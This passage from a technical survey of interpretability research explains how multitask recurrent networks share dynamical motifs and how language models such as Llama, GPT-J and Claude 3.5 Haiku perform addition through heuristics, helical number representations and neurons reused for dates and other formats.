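Arithmetic mixtures rarely include more than three operations. Neuroscientists have trained recurrent networks, which update the same set of units at every time step, on many more tasks. The tasks are simplified versions of laboratory experiments with animals. In a "pro" task, the network receives a direction on a circle and must respond in that direction, while an "anti" task requires the opposite direction. Some versions add a delay during which the network must remember the direction, and others require it to compare or categorize inputs. A separate rule input identifies the current task.

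Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied such networks with up to 15 tasks, building on earlier experiments with 20. The earlier work introduced a measure called fractional task variance. A unit's task variance for task A, written TV(A), is how much its activity varies across the different stimuli in that task, with noise switched off. The fractional version compares two tasks:

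FTV(A, B) = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B)).

A unit that varies only in task A scores 1, and one that varies only in task B scores −1. A unit with a variance of 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B scores 0.6. A score near 0 means the unit varies about equally in both tasks, though it could be doing something different in each.

Two of the 20 tasks presented a pair of stimuli and required the network to judge one and ignore the other. For these tasks, most units in an example network fell into three groups, with scores near 1, near −1 and near 0. Switching off the first group destroyed performance on the first task but left the other tasks intact, and switching off the second group did the same for the second task. Switching off the group with scores near 0 impaired performance on all the decision tasks. The network had learned a separate stage for each task to select the relevant stimulus,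 and a shared stage to make the decision. Across all 20 tasks, its units formed about 15 clusters, each active in tasks that needed a similar process.

Whether such clusters appeared depended mainly on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. More than 80% of networks whose units had no upper limit on their output formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with saturating functions, such as tanh, formed only two, the fewest the clustering method could report. Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in tanh networks, but as patterns spread over many units. They attribute the difference to how networks keep computations perpendicular when they would otherwise interfere. Two activity patterns without negative values, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. A tanh unit can be negative, so (1, 1) and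 (1, −1) are perpendicular even though each pattern uses both units. A search for clusters of units would therefore find the boundary between the patterns only in the first case.

To find out what the clusters compute, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, states that the network stays in once it reaches them. A ring of fixed points, one for each direction, can store a remembered direction. The group calls such a structure and the activity around it a dynamical motif. To test whether two tasks share a motif, they gradually changed the rule input from the first task's value to the second's and tracked the fixed points. If a point moves smoothly and keeps its stability, they count it as shared. A sudden jump suggests two separate mechanisms, although a different path between the inputs might connect them.

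In a network trained on a pro and an anti memory task, the stimulus drove activity to a different fixed point for each task. Both tasks then used the same ring to remember and produce the response. In the 15-task networks, two category tasks shared the pair of states that stored the category, but a delayed anti task and an immediate pro task shared nothing at the stimulus stage. Consistent with this, disabling one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. Three tasks with unusual requirements relied on their own motifs.

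Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise, and these still reused fixed points across tasks, so limited capacity doesn't explain the sharing. They think a more likely cause is the structure of the tasks, which share subtasks by design, and that gradient descent itself may also contribute.

Reuse also made new tasks easier to learn. The group trained networks on a delayed anti task and a pro memory task, froze the existing weights, and trained only a new rule input for the anti memory task. These networks learned it about as quickly as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier training included no anti task learned it much more slowly.

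Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, used this setup to test three measures of similarity between networks. They pretrained networks on different numbers of subtasks and compared each with a network trained freely on the combined task. More shared subtasks should make the internal dynamics more similar. Only the measure that compares how activity evolves over time showed the expected order; the other two compare only the shape of the activity's path. An analysis that compares only shape could therefore miss shared machinery. Their results for Mamba, a newer kind of network that also carries a state forward in time, suggest that it may learn such simple tasks without changing its recurrent dynamics.

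Networks trained on economic choice tasks show a similar split. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks, each trained on five tasks. The subspaces active during the rule cue largely overlapped for four of the tasks. The fifth task, which required working memory because its options appeared one after another, used a nearly perpendicular subspace.

### Skills that depend on broad training

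Each task described so far could also be learned alone, but in *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) constructed one that in practice could not. The input contains 64 random bits and four control bits. Each control bit selects its own set of four positions, and the network must say whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, a property called parity. When all four control bits are on, the network must give the parity of all 16 selected bits.

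Learning the combined task directly is extremely hard. The 16 relevant positions could be any of about 490 trillion subsets of the 64, and a guess that leaves out even one of them is no better than chance. Each smaller task depends on only four positions, which have 635,376 possible subsets. The parity of the 16 bits is also the parity of the four smaller answers, so a network that can already compute those answers only needs to combine them.

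Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, most within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it in two billion examples, even though every example came from that task. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks succeeded on the mixture, and they took longer. One explanation the group suggests is that the first layer computes the simple parities and the second combines them.

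If that explanation is right, the circuit for the combined task contains the circuits for the simple ones, so no boundary can separate them. The result also complicates studying a behaviour by training a toy model on it alone, because some skills may not develop under narrow training. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that narrow training works well in many real domains. In pruning experiments on the same kind of network, they found that unrelated skills were often entangled, to a degree that varied with the random seed.

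### Circuits made to overlap

Researchers can deliberately train a model so that its circuits overlap, though they usually have to discover how trained circuits overlap. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Evan, a researcher in the MATS mentoring programme, describes training transformers in which several known circuits pass through the same MLP block. The circuits cover four tasks, which are checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more left than right brackets, removing repeated letters, and keeping only the first occurrence of each letter.

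For each task, Evan wrote a simple program and assigned its steps to particular attention heads and MLPs. Training then rewarded the network for meeting three conditions. First, it had to give the right answer. Second, when an assigned component received its activation from another input, the network's output had to change exactly as the program's would. Third, the answer had to stay the same when the activations of unassigned components were swapped. The second condition trains each component to perform its assigned step, and the third discourages the network from using unassigned components to compute the answer.

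The method gives researchers networks with known circuits, which they can use to test tools for separating circuits. It can't show how often circuits overlap after ordinary training, because the designer chose the overlap. The circuits share only MLP blocks, because Evan kept them in separate attention heads. Evan hoped that individual neurons would serve several circuits but did not test this, so the circuits could still use different neurons within a shared block.

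### From a few tasks to thousands

Networks shared the most machinery when tasks had a step in common and an input told the network which task to perform. A network that only adds or subtracts can send both operations through the same nodes and select the result at the end. Tasks were most separate when the network had to produce several answers at once, as in Xu's design, or when they needed different memory or different arrangements of the same numbers. In every case, the degree of sharing found depended on the size of the component examined. Addition and subtraction shared nodes but represented carries and borrows along different directions, and the activation function determined whether a recurrent network's clusters were visible in its units.

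These experiments are less informative about how the balance between dedicated and shared machinery changes as the number of tasks grows. Three tasks that each need ten directions fit easily into a trunk with 128 dimensions, so a small network has room to keep them separate. A thousand such tasks would need 10,000 directions if none were shared, so the same trunk would have to reuse directions or store them in superposition.

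The researchers also chose tasks that were likely to have something in common, such as operations on the same numbers or variations on one laboratory experiment. Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, but a thousand form 499,500, and the tasks in most of those pairs may share little beyond the language they are written in. The researchers usually gave each task a similar share of the training examples, whereas ordinary text contains some tasks constantly and others almost never. Most of these networks received an explicit label for each task, while a language model has to infer the task from its text. The researchers also had a complete list of tasks to test, and nobody has such a list for the tasks a language model has learned.

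## How language models add two numbers

Researchers have studied addition closely in both single-task networks and language models, so it is the best task for comparing their mechanisms in detail. A language model learns addition from ordinary text, along with everything else. Many models have a separate token for every whole number up to a limit (999 in Llama 3), so they must produce an answer like 264 in a single step.

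*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier work into studies that find an algorithm in language models, such as the clock, and studies that find a collection of heuristics. Each heuristic is a rule that holds for some inputs and contributes to the answer but doesn't compute it alone.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" for each of the four basic operations. To find which components affect the answer, they patched in activations from a random second prompt and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the right answer towards the second prompt's answer.

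In Llama3-8B, six attention heads and all the MLP blocks recovered 97% of the model's performance on addition. Three of the heads are used for all four arithmetic operations, and each copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last position. A simple classifier could extract the answer from the model's activations only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The researchers therefore looked for the calculation in the MLP blocks of the later layers.

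They patched the neurons in these blocks one at a time and ranked them by effect. When they kept only the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages, the model still answered correctly. They computed these averages over arithmetic prompts, so information common to those prompts stayed in the network.

The group then plotted each top neuron's activity for every pair of operands up to 300 and checked which number tokens its output promotes. They identified five types of heuristic:

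- **Range:** an operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** an operand or the result has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** the two numbers are equal.
- **Several results:** the neuron promotes a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type occurs only in division.

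The group counted a neuron as implementing a heuristic if the inputs that most strongly activated it overlapped by at least 60% with the inputs the heuristic covers. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons implemented at least one heuristic, and many implemented several. The group listed the heuristic types by inspecting neurons, and acknowledges that the list reflects what people find easy to recognise.

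Three real neurons from Llama3-8B show how weak rules can single out an answer. Take 122 + 142 = 264. A neuron in the last layer is active when the result lies between about 240 and 270. Another neuron in that layer promotes numbers that end in 63 or 64, such as 164, 263 and 464. A neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Both operands do, so later neurons could work out that the sum leaves a remainder of 4. Suppose, for simplicity, that each rule adds one vote:

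| Candidate | Between 240 and 270 | Ends in 63 or 64 | Leaves remainder 4 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 263 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 254 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 164 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 265 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each rule alone allows other numbers, but only 264 satisfies all three. In the model, many more neurons contribute to the answer, with different strengths.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account with two ablations. In one, they switched off every neuron that implements a given heuristic. Accuracy on prompts that the heuristic covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. In the other, they identified the heuristics that cover a given prompt and switched off the neurons that best match them. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that don't cover the prompt. In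 Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The same removal had the same effect at every training checkpoint the group examined, from the earliest one with good arithmetic performance onward. The group found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, by contrast, first relied on memorised answers.

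Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right. Across the four operations, the prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but together those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. The group had expected errors to occur where too few heuristics apply.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with GPT-J as the main example. In GPT-J, the representation of a number after the first layer had strong periodic components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. It also had a part that grows roughly in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, because that component was large and because people write numbers in base 10. They then modelled each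 number a with nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle combined with a line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle with period 10 but at different heights on the helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number and patched in a representation of the original one. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer:

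| What they patched in | Largest rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The model's real activation | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions with the most variance | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the residual stream harmed performance about as much as removing the number's whole representation.

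Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the clock algorithm:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b.
4. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The split at layer 19 is based on patching results. The outputs of MLP blocks 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix for a + b and affect the answer mostly through later components. From layer 19 onwards, the MLP blocks have a larger direct effect on the logits.

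Of the four circles, those with short periods determine the sum's last digit, while the straight line and the circle with the longest period determine its rough size. For 36 + 59 = 95, suppose each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of its angular distance from the right answer, with equal weights. The right answer scores 4 and 94 scores only 1.12, but 85 and 105 each score 3.81 because they match 95 on every circle except the one with the longest period. Since 195 matches 95 on all four circles, only the straight line can rule it out.

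The account extends to neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark used attribution patching to select 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons fixed at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. They then replaced the input to each selected neuron with a fitted sum of waves in a, b and a + b, plus linear terms. With these fitted inputs, the neurons performed roughly 75% as well as with their real inputs.

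The main gap is in step 3, where Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use trigonometric identities to combine the two helices but could not isolate that computation. They also say the clock could be one of several methods. The helix for a + b had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate, at 98% compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. They suggest that Llama's more complicated type of MLP explains the weaker effect. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the helix did worse than the nine directions with the most variance, so those tasks may use other structure.

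### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks with 30 million features, each active on few inputs and often easier to interpret than a neuron. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

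"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the result. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes the exact last digit. When one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, a "lookup table" feature for that pair activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

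The model gets 95 by combining the estimate with the last digit. Numbers that end in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92. This also handles the carry. Adding the tens digits alone gives 8, which would make the answer 85, but 92 is closer to 95. The estimate doesn't need to be exact, because any error smaller than 5 leaves the right answer closest.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The traced computation does not follow this method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

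The tracing method has important limits, because the substitute reproduces the model imperfectly and does not explain which positions the attention heads attend to. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They also tested the lookup feature in the model itself. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the last digit of a prediction changed from 5 to 8, as expected, though the addition in that text was only implicit.

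### Carries as an approximate quantity

More recent work suggests that rough estimates also matter in longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer digit by digit from the left, so each digit depends on the carry from columns it has not yet written.

The group defines a "carry potential" for each digit, which adds up the columns to its right with decreasing weight:

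Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If so, mistakes should be most common where Φ is close to a whole number, and the written digit should be off by one. In their maps of the final layer's activations, wrong answers mostly fell in the gaps between clusters for neighbouring digits. Position along these gaps changed smoothly with Φ.

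In the earlier example of 555 + 448, Φ for the hundreds digit is 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03. The single-task networks that Quirke and colleagues studied settle a close case like this by checking one column further to the right. A model that relies on a noisy estimate of Φ cannot make this check. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.05, an invented figure, the estimate would fall below 1 about 27% of the time. With the same error, a mistake at Φ = 1.51 would be extremely unlikely.

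Simple classifiers could often decode both the correct digit and the model's wrong one from the same activation. The researchers used this to correct errors by checking whether the chosen digit agreed with the decoded column sum and carry potential. Most of the analysis concerns the final layer, so it describes the result of the calculation better than it describes the components that produce it.

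### One mechanism at several granularities

These accounts overlap, despite their different names. For example, a neuron's input might follow a wave with period 10 that peaks at 1 when the sum ends in 5 and is 0.81 when the sum ends in 4 or 6. If the neuron responds only to inputs above 0.9, it is active exactly when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a digit-pattern heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit it with a period of 10. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature with the same behaviour belongs to the last-digit path.

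Waves can also produce range heuristics. With the same threshold, a wave of period 100 that peaks at 95 activates a neuron for sums from 88 to 102. The neuron would also respond around 195, unless the linear part of the helix prevented this. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a link between neurons and waves in a Llama model, where a sparse set of addition neurons in layer 18 falls into groups by Fourier period.

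*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of neuron by the digit it affects. The researchers searched several models for neurons whose activity differs between digit sums in one column, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3 in the units. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer belonged to a group for units, tens or hundreds, and the groups overlapped little.

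They then ran 347 + 231 but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512. The expected answer is 573, which has the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773. Across 200 such pairs, replacing the units group in Llama 3 8B produced the predicted mixture 51% of the time, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%, so the groups control the digits only partly.

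When the new units digits should have produced a carry, the model mostly changed the units digit and left the tens digit unchanged. The carry must therefore come largely from elsewhere, which is consistent with the separate size estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Baeumel and colleagues also found individual neurons that follow familiar heuristics in the groups where those heuristics would be useful. A neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits but call this evidence preliminary.

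The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues don't distinguish between a bag of heuristics and a Fourier algorithm, because removing neurons tuned to even results should hurt sums with even results most in either case. The weakness of single neurons doesn't rule out an algorithm either. In the modular addition network that He and colleagues analysed, every neuron is unreliable, yet their combined outputs give an exact answer. The difference is that researchers have one compact formula for all the neurons' contributions in modular addition, whereas the helix provides only a partial formula for language models.

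Some heuristics don't fit the helix. Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron in Llama3-8B that is active when the result is a multiple of 8, such as 192. The four circles repeat together every 100 numbers, so 192 and 292 are at the same points on them, but 292 is not a multiple of 8. The neuron must therefore use information beyond the circles.

The studies also tested different conditions, which may account for part of the disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 300 and bare prompts, on which GPT-J got 23% of additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used operands below 100 and added instructions, which raised accuracy considerably. They also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. The main example in the heuristics study was a Llama model, and the helix had the least causal effect in Llama.

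### Exact and heuristic computation can coexist

The distinction between heuristics and exact computation looks less sharp in a related task, comparing quantities with units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" An exact method would convert both quantities to one unit and compare them. A model could also guess from which numeral is larger or which unit is larger. These two cues conflict here, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is longer than a centimetre.

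All the models became less accurate as the two quantities got closer. The group then tested how well different kinds of information predict a model's preference for one answer over the other. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, they explained these shares of the variance:

| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact difference between the quantities | 69% | 2% |
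| Both quantities on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Which numeral and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

Comparisons counted as close if one quantity was less than about 1.6 times the other. Even for close comparisons, the two crude cues predict the model's behaviour well, while the exact difference predicts almost nothing.

Sasaki and colleagues also learned subspaces of the model's activations for the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. Replacing these subspaces changed the answer as predicted more often than replacing subspaces for the two converted quantities. This supports the idea that the model compares numerals and units separately. However, the group calculated the predicted answer by adding the two differences exactly, so a model that compared them separately and then added the differences exactly would produce the same result.

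The group say their methods do not rule out exact computation, which may exist alongside heuristics in the same model. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason in writing often writes out the correct unit conversion. On easy comparisons, it may write only that one quantity is clearly larger.

Sasaki's group also defines a heuristic differently from Nikankin and colleagues, as a cue that would give a wrong answer on some inputs if used alone, regardless of what the neurons do. By that definition, the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a heuristic for the whole sum, even though it computes the last digit exactly.

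### What carries over from single-task networks

The modular addition networks and the language models both represent numbers as points on circles, and in both, many neurons have activations that vary periodically with the sum. The periods in modular addition networks depend on the random starting weights, while those in language models (2, 5, 10 and 100) reflect decimal notation.

A model can learn to add without developing these codes. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines whether Fourier structure appears. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1000, which leads to circular representations. If the whole answer is one token, several strategies work, and the representations depend on the optimizer, which updates the weights during training.

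Nanda and colleagues found a single exact algorithm that occupied their whole network, but studies of language models have not found one. In Nanda and colleagues' network, simple formulas could replace most of the neurons with no loss of accuracy. In GPT-J, which was only 80.5% accurate to begin with, replacing 1% of the neurons with similar formulas preserved roughly three quarters of the performance that those neurons support. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the newer models in these studies are mostly small, so the largest models of 2026 may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

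The boundary around addition is also much less clear in a language model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic and left many other abilities comparatively intact, which is evidence for a boundary around arithmetic as a whole. Within arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues found an average overlap of 54% between the top neurons for any two of the four operations. They describe this as relatively low, but it means that two operations share about 70% of their top neurons, while two random sets of the same size would overlap by less than 1%. Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons by their sensitivity to digits instead of their effect on the answer, and found an overlap of only 9% to 20% between the top 100 for addition and subtraction. How separate the two operations look therefore depends heavily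 on how researchers select the neurons.

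## Whether arithmetic machinery is reused across formats and subjects

Besides solving bare sums, a language model may have to add numbers written as words, work out a date or fill in a table. It could use the same units for all of these or learn a separate mechanism for each. If it uses the same units, an explanation based on bare sums will also cover the addition in these other tasks. The circuits for dates and tables would then contain the addition circuit, so they would not be separate circuits.

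### An addition feature in citations and tables

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at text that activates Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and much of it contained no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, the feature was active where the model had to predict the minute a measurement ended. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted 45. In a table of costs, the feature was active at an entry of 35,820, which follows 26,880 in a column that rises by about 9,000 per row.

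Academic citations were another common case. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, here 1995. Lindsey and colleagues traced the prediction of this year and found five features they had already seen in bare sums, combined with features for the journal's founding date. When they replaced the lookup feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

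The model can also use a sum without writing it down. It correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the traced computation, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to write 9. Other features indicate that the expression has a further step, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result.

These cases show that the model can use one feature across several subjects, but not how often it does so. The researchers started from text that activates the feature, so they would have missed additions that the model performs without that feature. They ran their causal test on only one citation, and they did not establish how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

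### Months as numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and four universities asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They report that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Llama also represents the months on a circle, with December next to January, so it could in principle find the answer by moving six places around the circle. A network trained only on these questions could learn a cycle of twelve directly, just as the modular addition networks learned a cycle of 113.

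To find where this happens, the group looked for small subspaces they could swap between two questions to change the answer predictably. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, swapping the month worked 93% of the time and swapping the number of months worked 97.5%. Just after that block, the month could no longer be swapped cleanly, but swapping the whole answer worked 85% of the time. The block therefore appears to combine the month and the number of months.

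At that point the answer could be represented as either a month or a number. The group tested this by copying the result of a month question into an unrelated sum. When they copied the result of "six months after August", the model completed the sum with 14. Such transfers produced the expected number in more than 60% of cases and never made a month more likely. The transfers also gave different results for sums of 9 and 21, although both lead to September. A mechanism with a cycle of twelve would have treated 9 and 21 as the same.

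The 60% includes cases where the model wrote a number exactly 100 too high, such as 114. This error makes sense if the sum is stored on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each one. The group suggests that the model never needs to represent the hundreds when it works with months.

Transfers in the other direction also worked. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February. Across different sums, these transfers succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own.

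Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the same work, describes the addition as several small problems solved in parallel. For 6 + 8, the model computes the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. A separate cluster of neurons handles each remainder. Using bare sums, the group identified 28 such neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Nearly all the neurons they selected for months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28.

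The group then ran two ablations on all four tasks. In one they set the 28 neurons to zero, and in the other they set every other MLP neuron in layer 18 to zero. The table gives the model's accuracy, with calendar and clock questions limited to one full cycle:

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
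| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The 28 neurons are thus nearly sufficient within their own MLP block, as long as the rest of the model stays intact. Without them the model still does much better than chance, so other units must contribute. Every task in the table involves addition, so the ablations don't show whether the neurons are also used for unrelated tasks.

Reusing addition in this way seems to make the model worse at calendar questions. The model always named the right month when the sum was 12 or less. Accuracy fell to 55% for higher sums, where the model had to start again from January, and to 31% for sums above 24. If the model counted around a circle of months instead, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January". The addition often succeeded even when the answer was wrong. When the group copied the results of wrongly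 answered questions into bare sums, the correct total appeared 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had often reached 30 but failed to convert it to June.

Goodfire suggests that training favours reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters. That may be only part of the reason, since the recurrent networks that Driscoll and colleagues trained still shared machinery when they had far more units.

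The account is least clear for weekdays. Results copied from weekday questions into sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5, but another of the group's experiments worked best with Saturday as day 0. Moving the model's activations to new points on the circles changed its answers reliably only when the group amplified the circles tenfold. The study tests one model, only on questions that count forwards, and doesn't explain how the model converts 14 to February.

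### Symbols, code and word problems

The format of a problem can greatly affect whether a model solves it. Llama-3.2-1B got 21% of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% as Python code. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tests whether this model and two larger Llama models use different neurons for different formats. In all three formats, the models answer with a single number token.

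For each format, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers by their causal effect on the answer, using only problems the model had solved. They then measured how many of the top neurons all three formats shared. The overlap peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined, whereas it should have kept growing with longer lists if the formats shared only general-purpose neurons. The most important neurons therefore form a small shared core, while those further down the list are more specific to one format.

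In one test, the researchers kept the core and replaced the other late MLP neurons with their average activity. The model retained nearly all its performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more neurons. In another, they replaced only the core with averages, and performance dropped quickly, whereas replacing random neurons in the same way had little effect. Both tests left attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the formats may still differ in how the model reads a problem and finds the numbers in it.

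Another experiment used pairs of numbers that the model handled correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. The researchers copied the core's activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 core neurons per layer fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons fixed almost none.

The researchers conclude that the model fails on some formats because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The repairs support only part of this. They show that later layers can read these neurons in the same way in both formats. But many of the shared neurons respond to properties of the result, so copying their values from a successful run supplies much of the right answer. The repairs therefore don't show what went wrong in the failed run, where the model might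 have misread the problem at an earlier stage.

Shared neurons also don't always respond to the same things in every format. The researchers assigned each neuron one or more heuristic types, such as responding to a range of results. Only 31% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same set of types in every format, although the sets for any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. 167 neurons responded to a range of operand values in symbolic problems, 175 in word problems and only 96 in code. The number that responded to a range of results varied much less, between 387 and 411. One would expect this if the formats differ mostly in how they present the operands, though the totals aren't enough to tell whether individual neurons kept their role.

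### Addition and subtraction

A model that shares neurons across formats of one operation doesn't necessarily share them between operations. In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues found that the top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction overlapped by 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. They conclude that the circuits are mostly distinct. But two random sets of 100 neurons from one of the model's layers would overlap by less than 1% on average, so the circuits are far from independent.

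The model seems to organise both addition and subtraction by digit, but with mostly different neurons for each. When the group replaced the activity of one column's neurons with their activity from another subtraction problem, only the matching digit of the answer changed in 49% of cases for the units, 19.5% for the tens and 51% for the hundreds. The rates for addition were somewhat higher.

The top 100 neurons are a small sample of the digit groups, which together contain most of the neurons in each relevant layer. The researchers selected neurons using only problems without carries or borrows, and they did not test whether removing the addition neurons would harm subtraction. Ranking neurons by their effect on the answer, as Nikankin and colleagues did, gives a much larger overlap.

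The small transformers that learned both addition and subtraction reused most of their nodes for the two operations, but represented carries and borrows along mostly different directions. Llama might also share components between the two operations while using different neurons for each.

### Number words in three languages

Spelling out the numbers is a harder test of reuse than putting numerals into a new sentence. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models came from six families and had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters.

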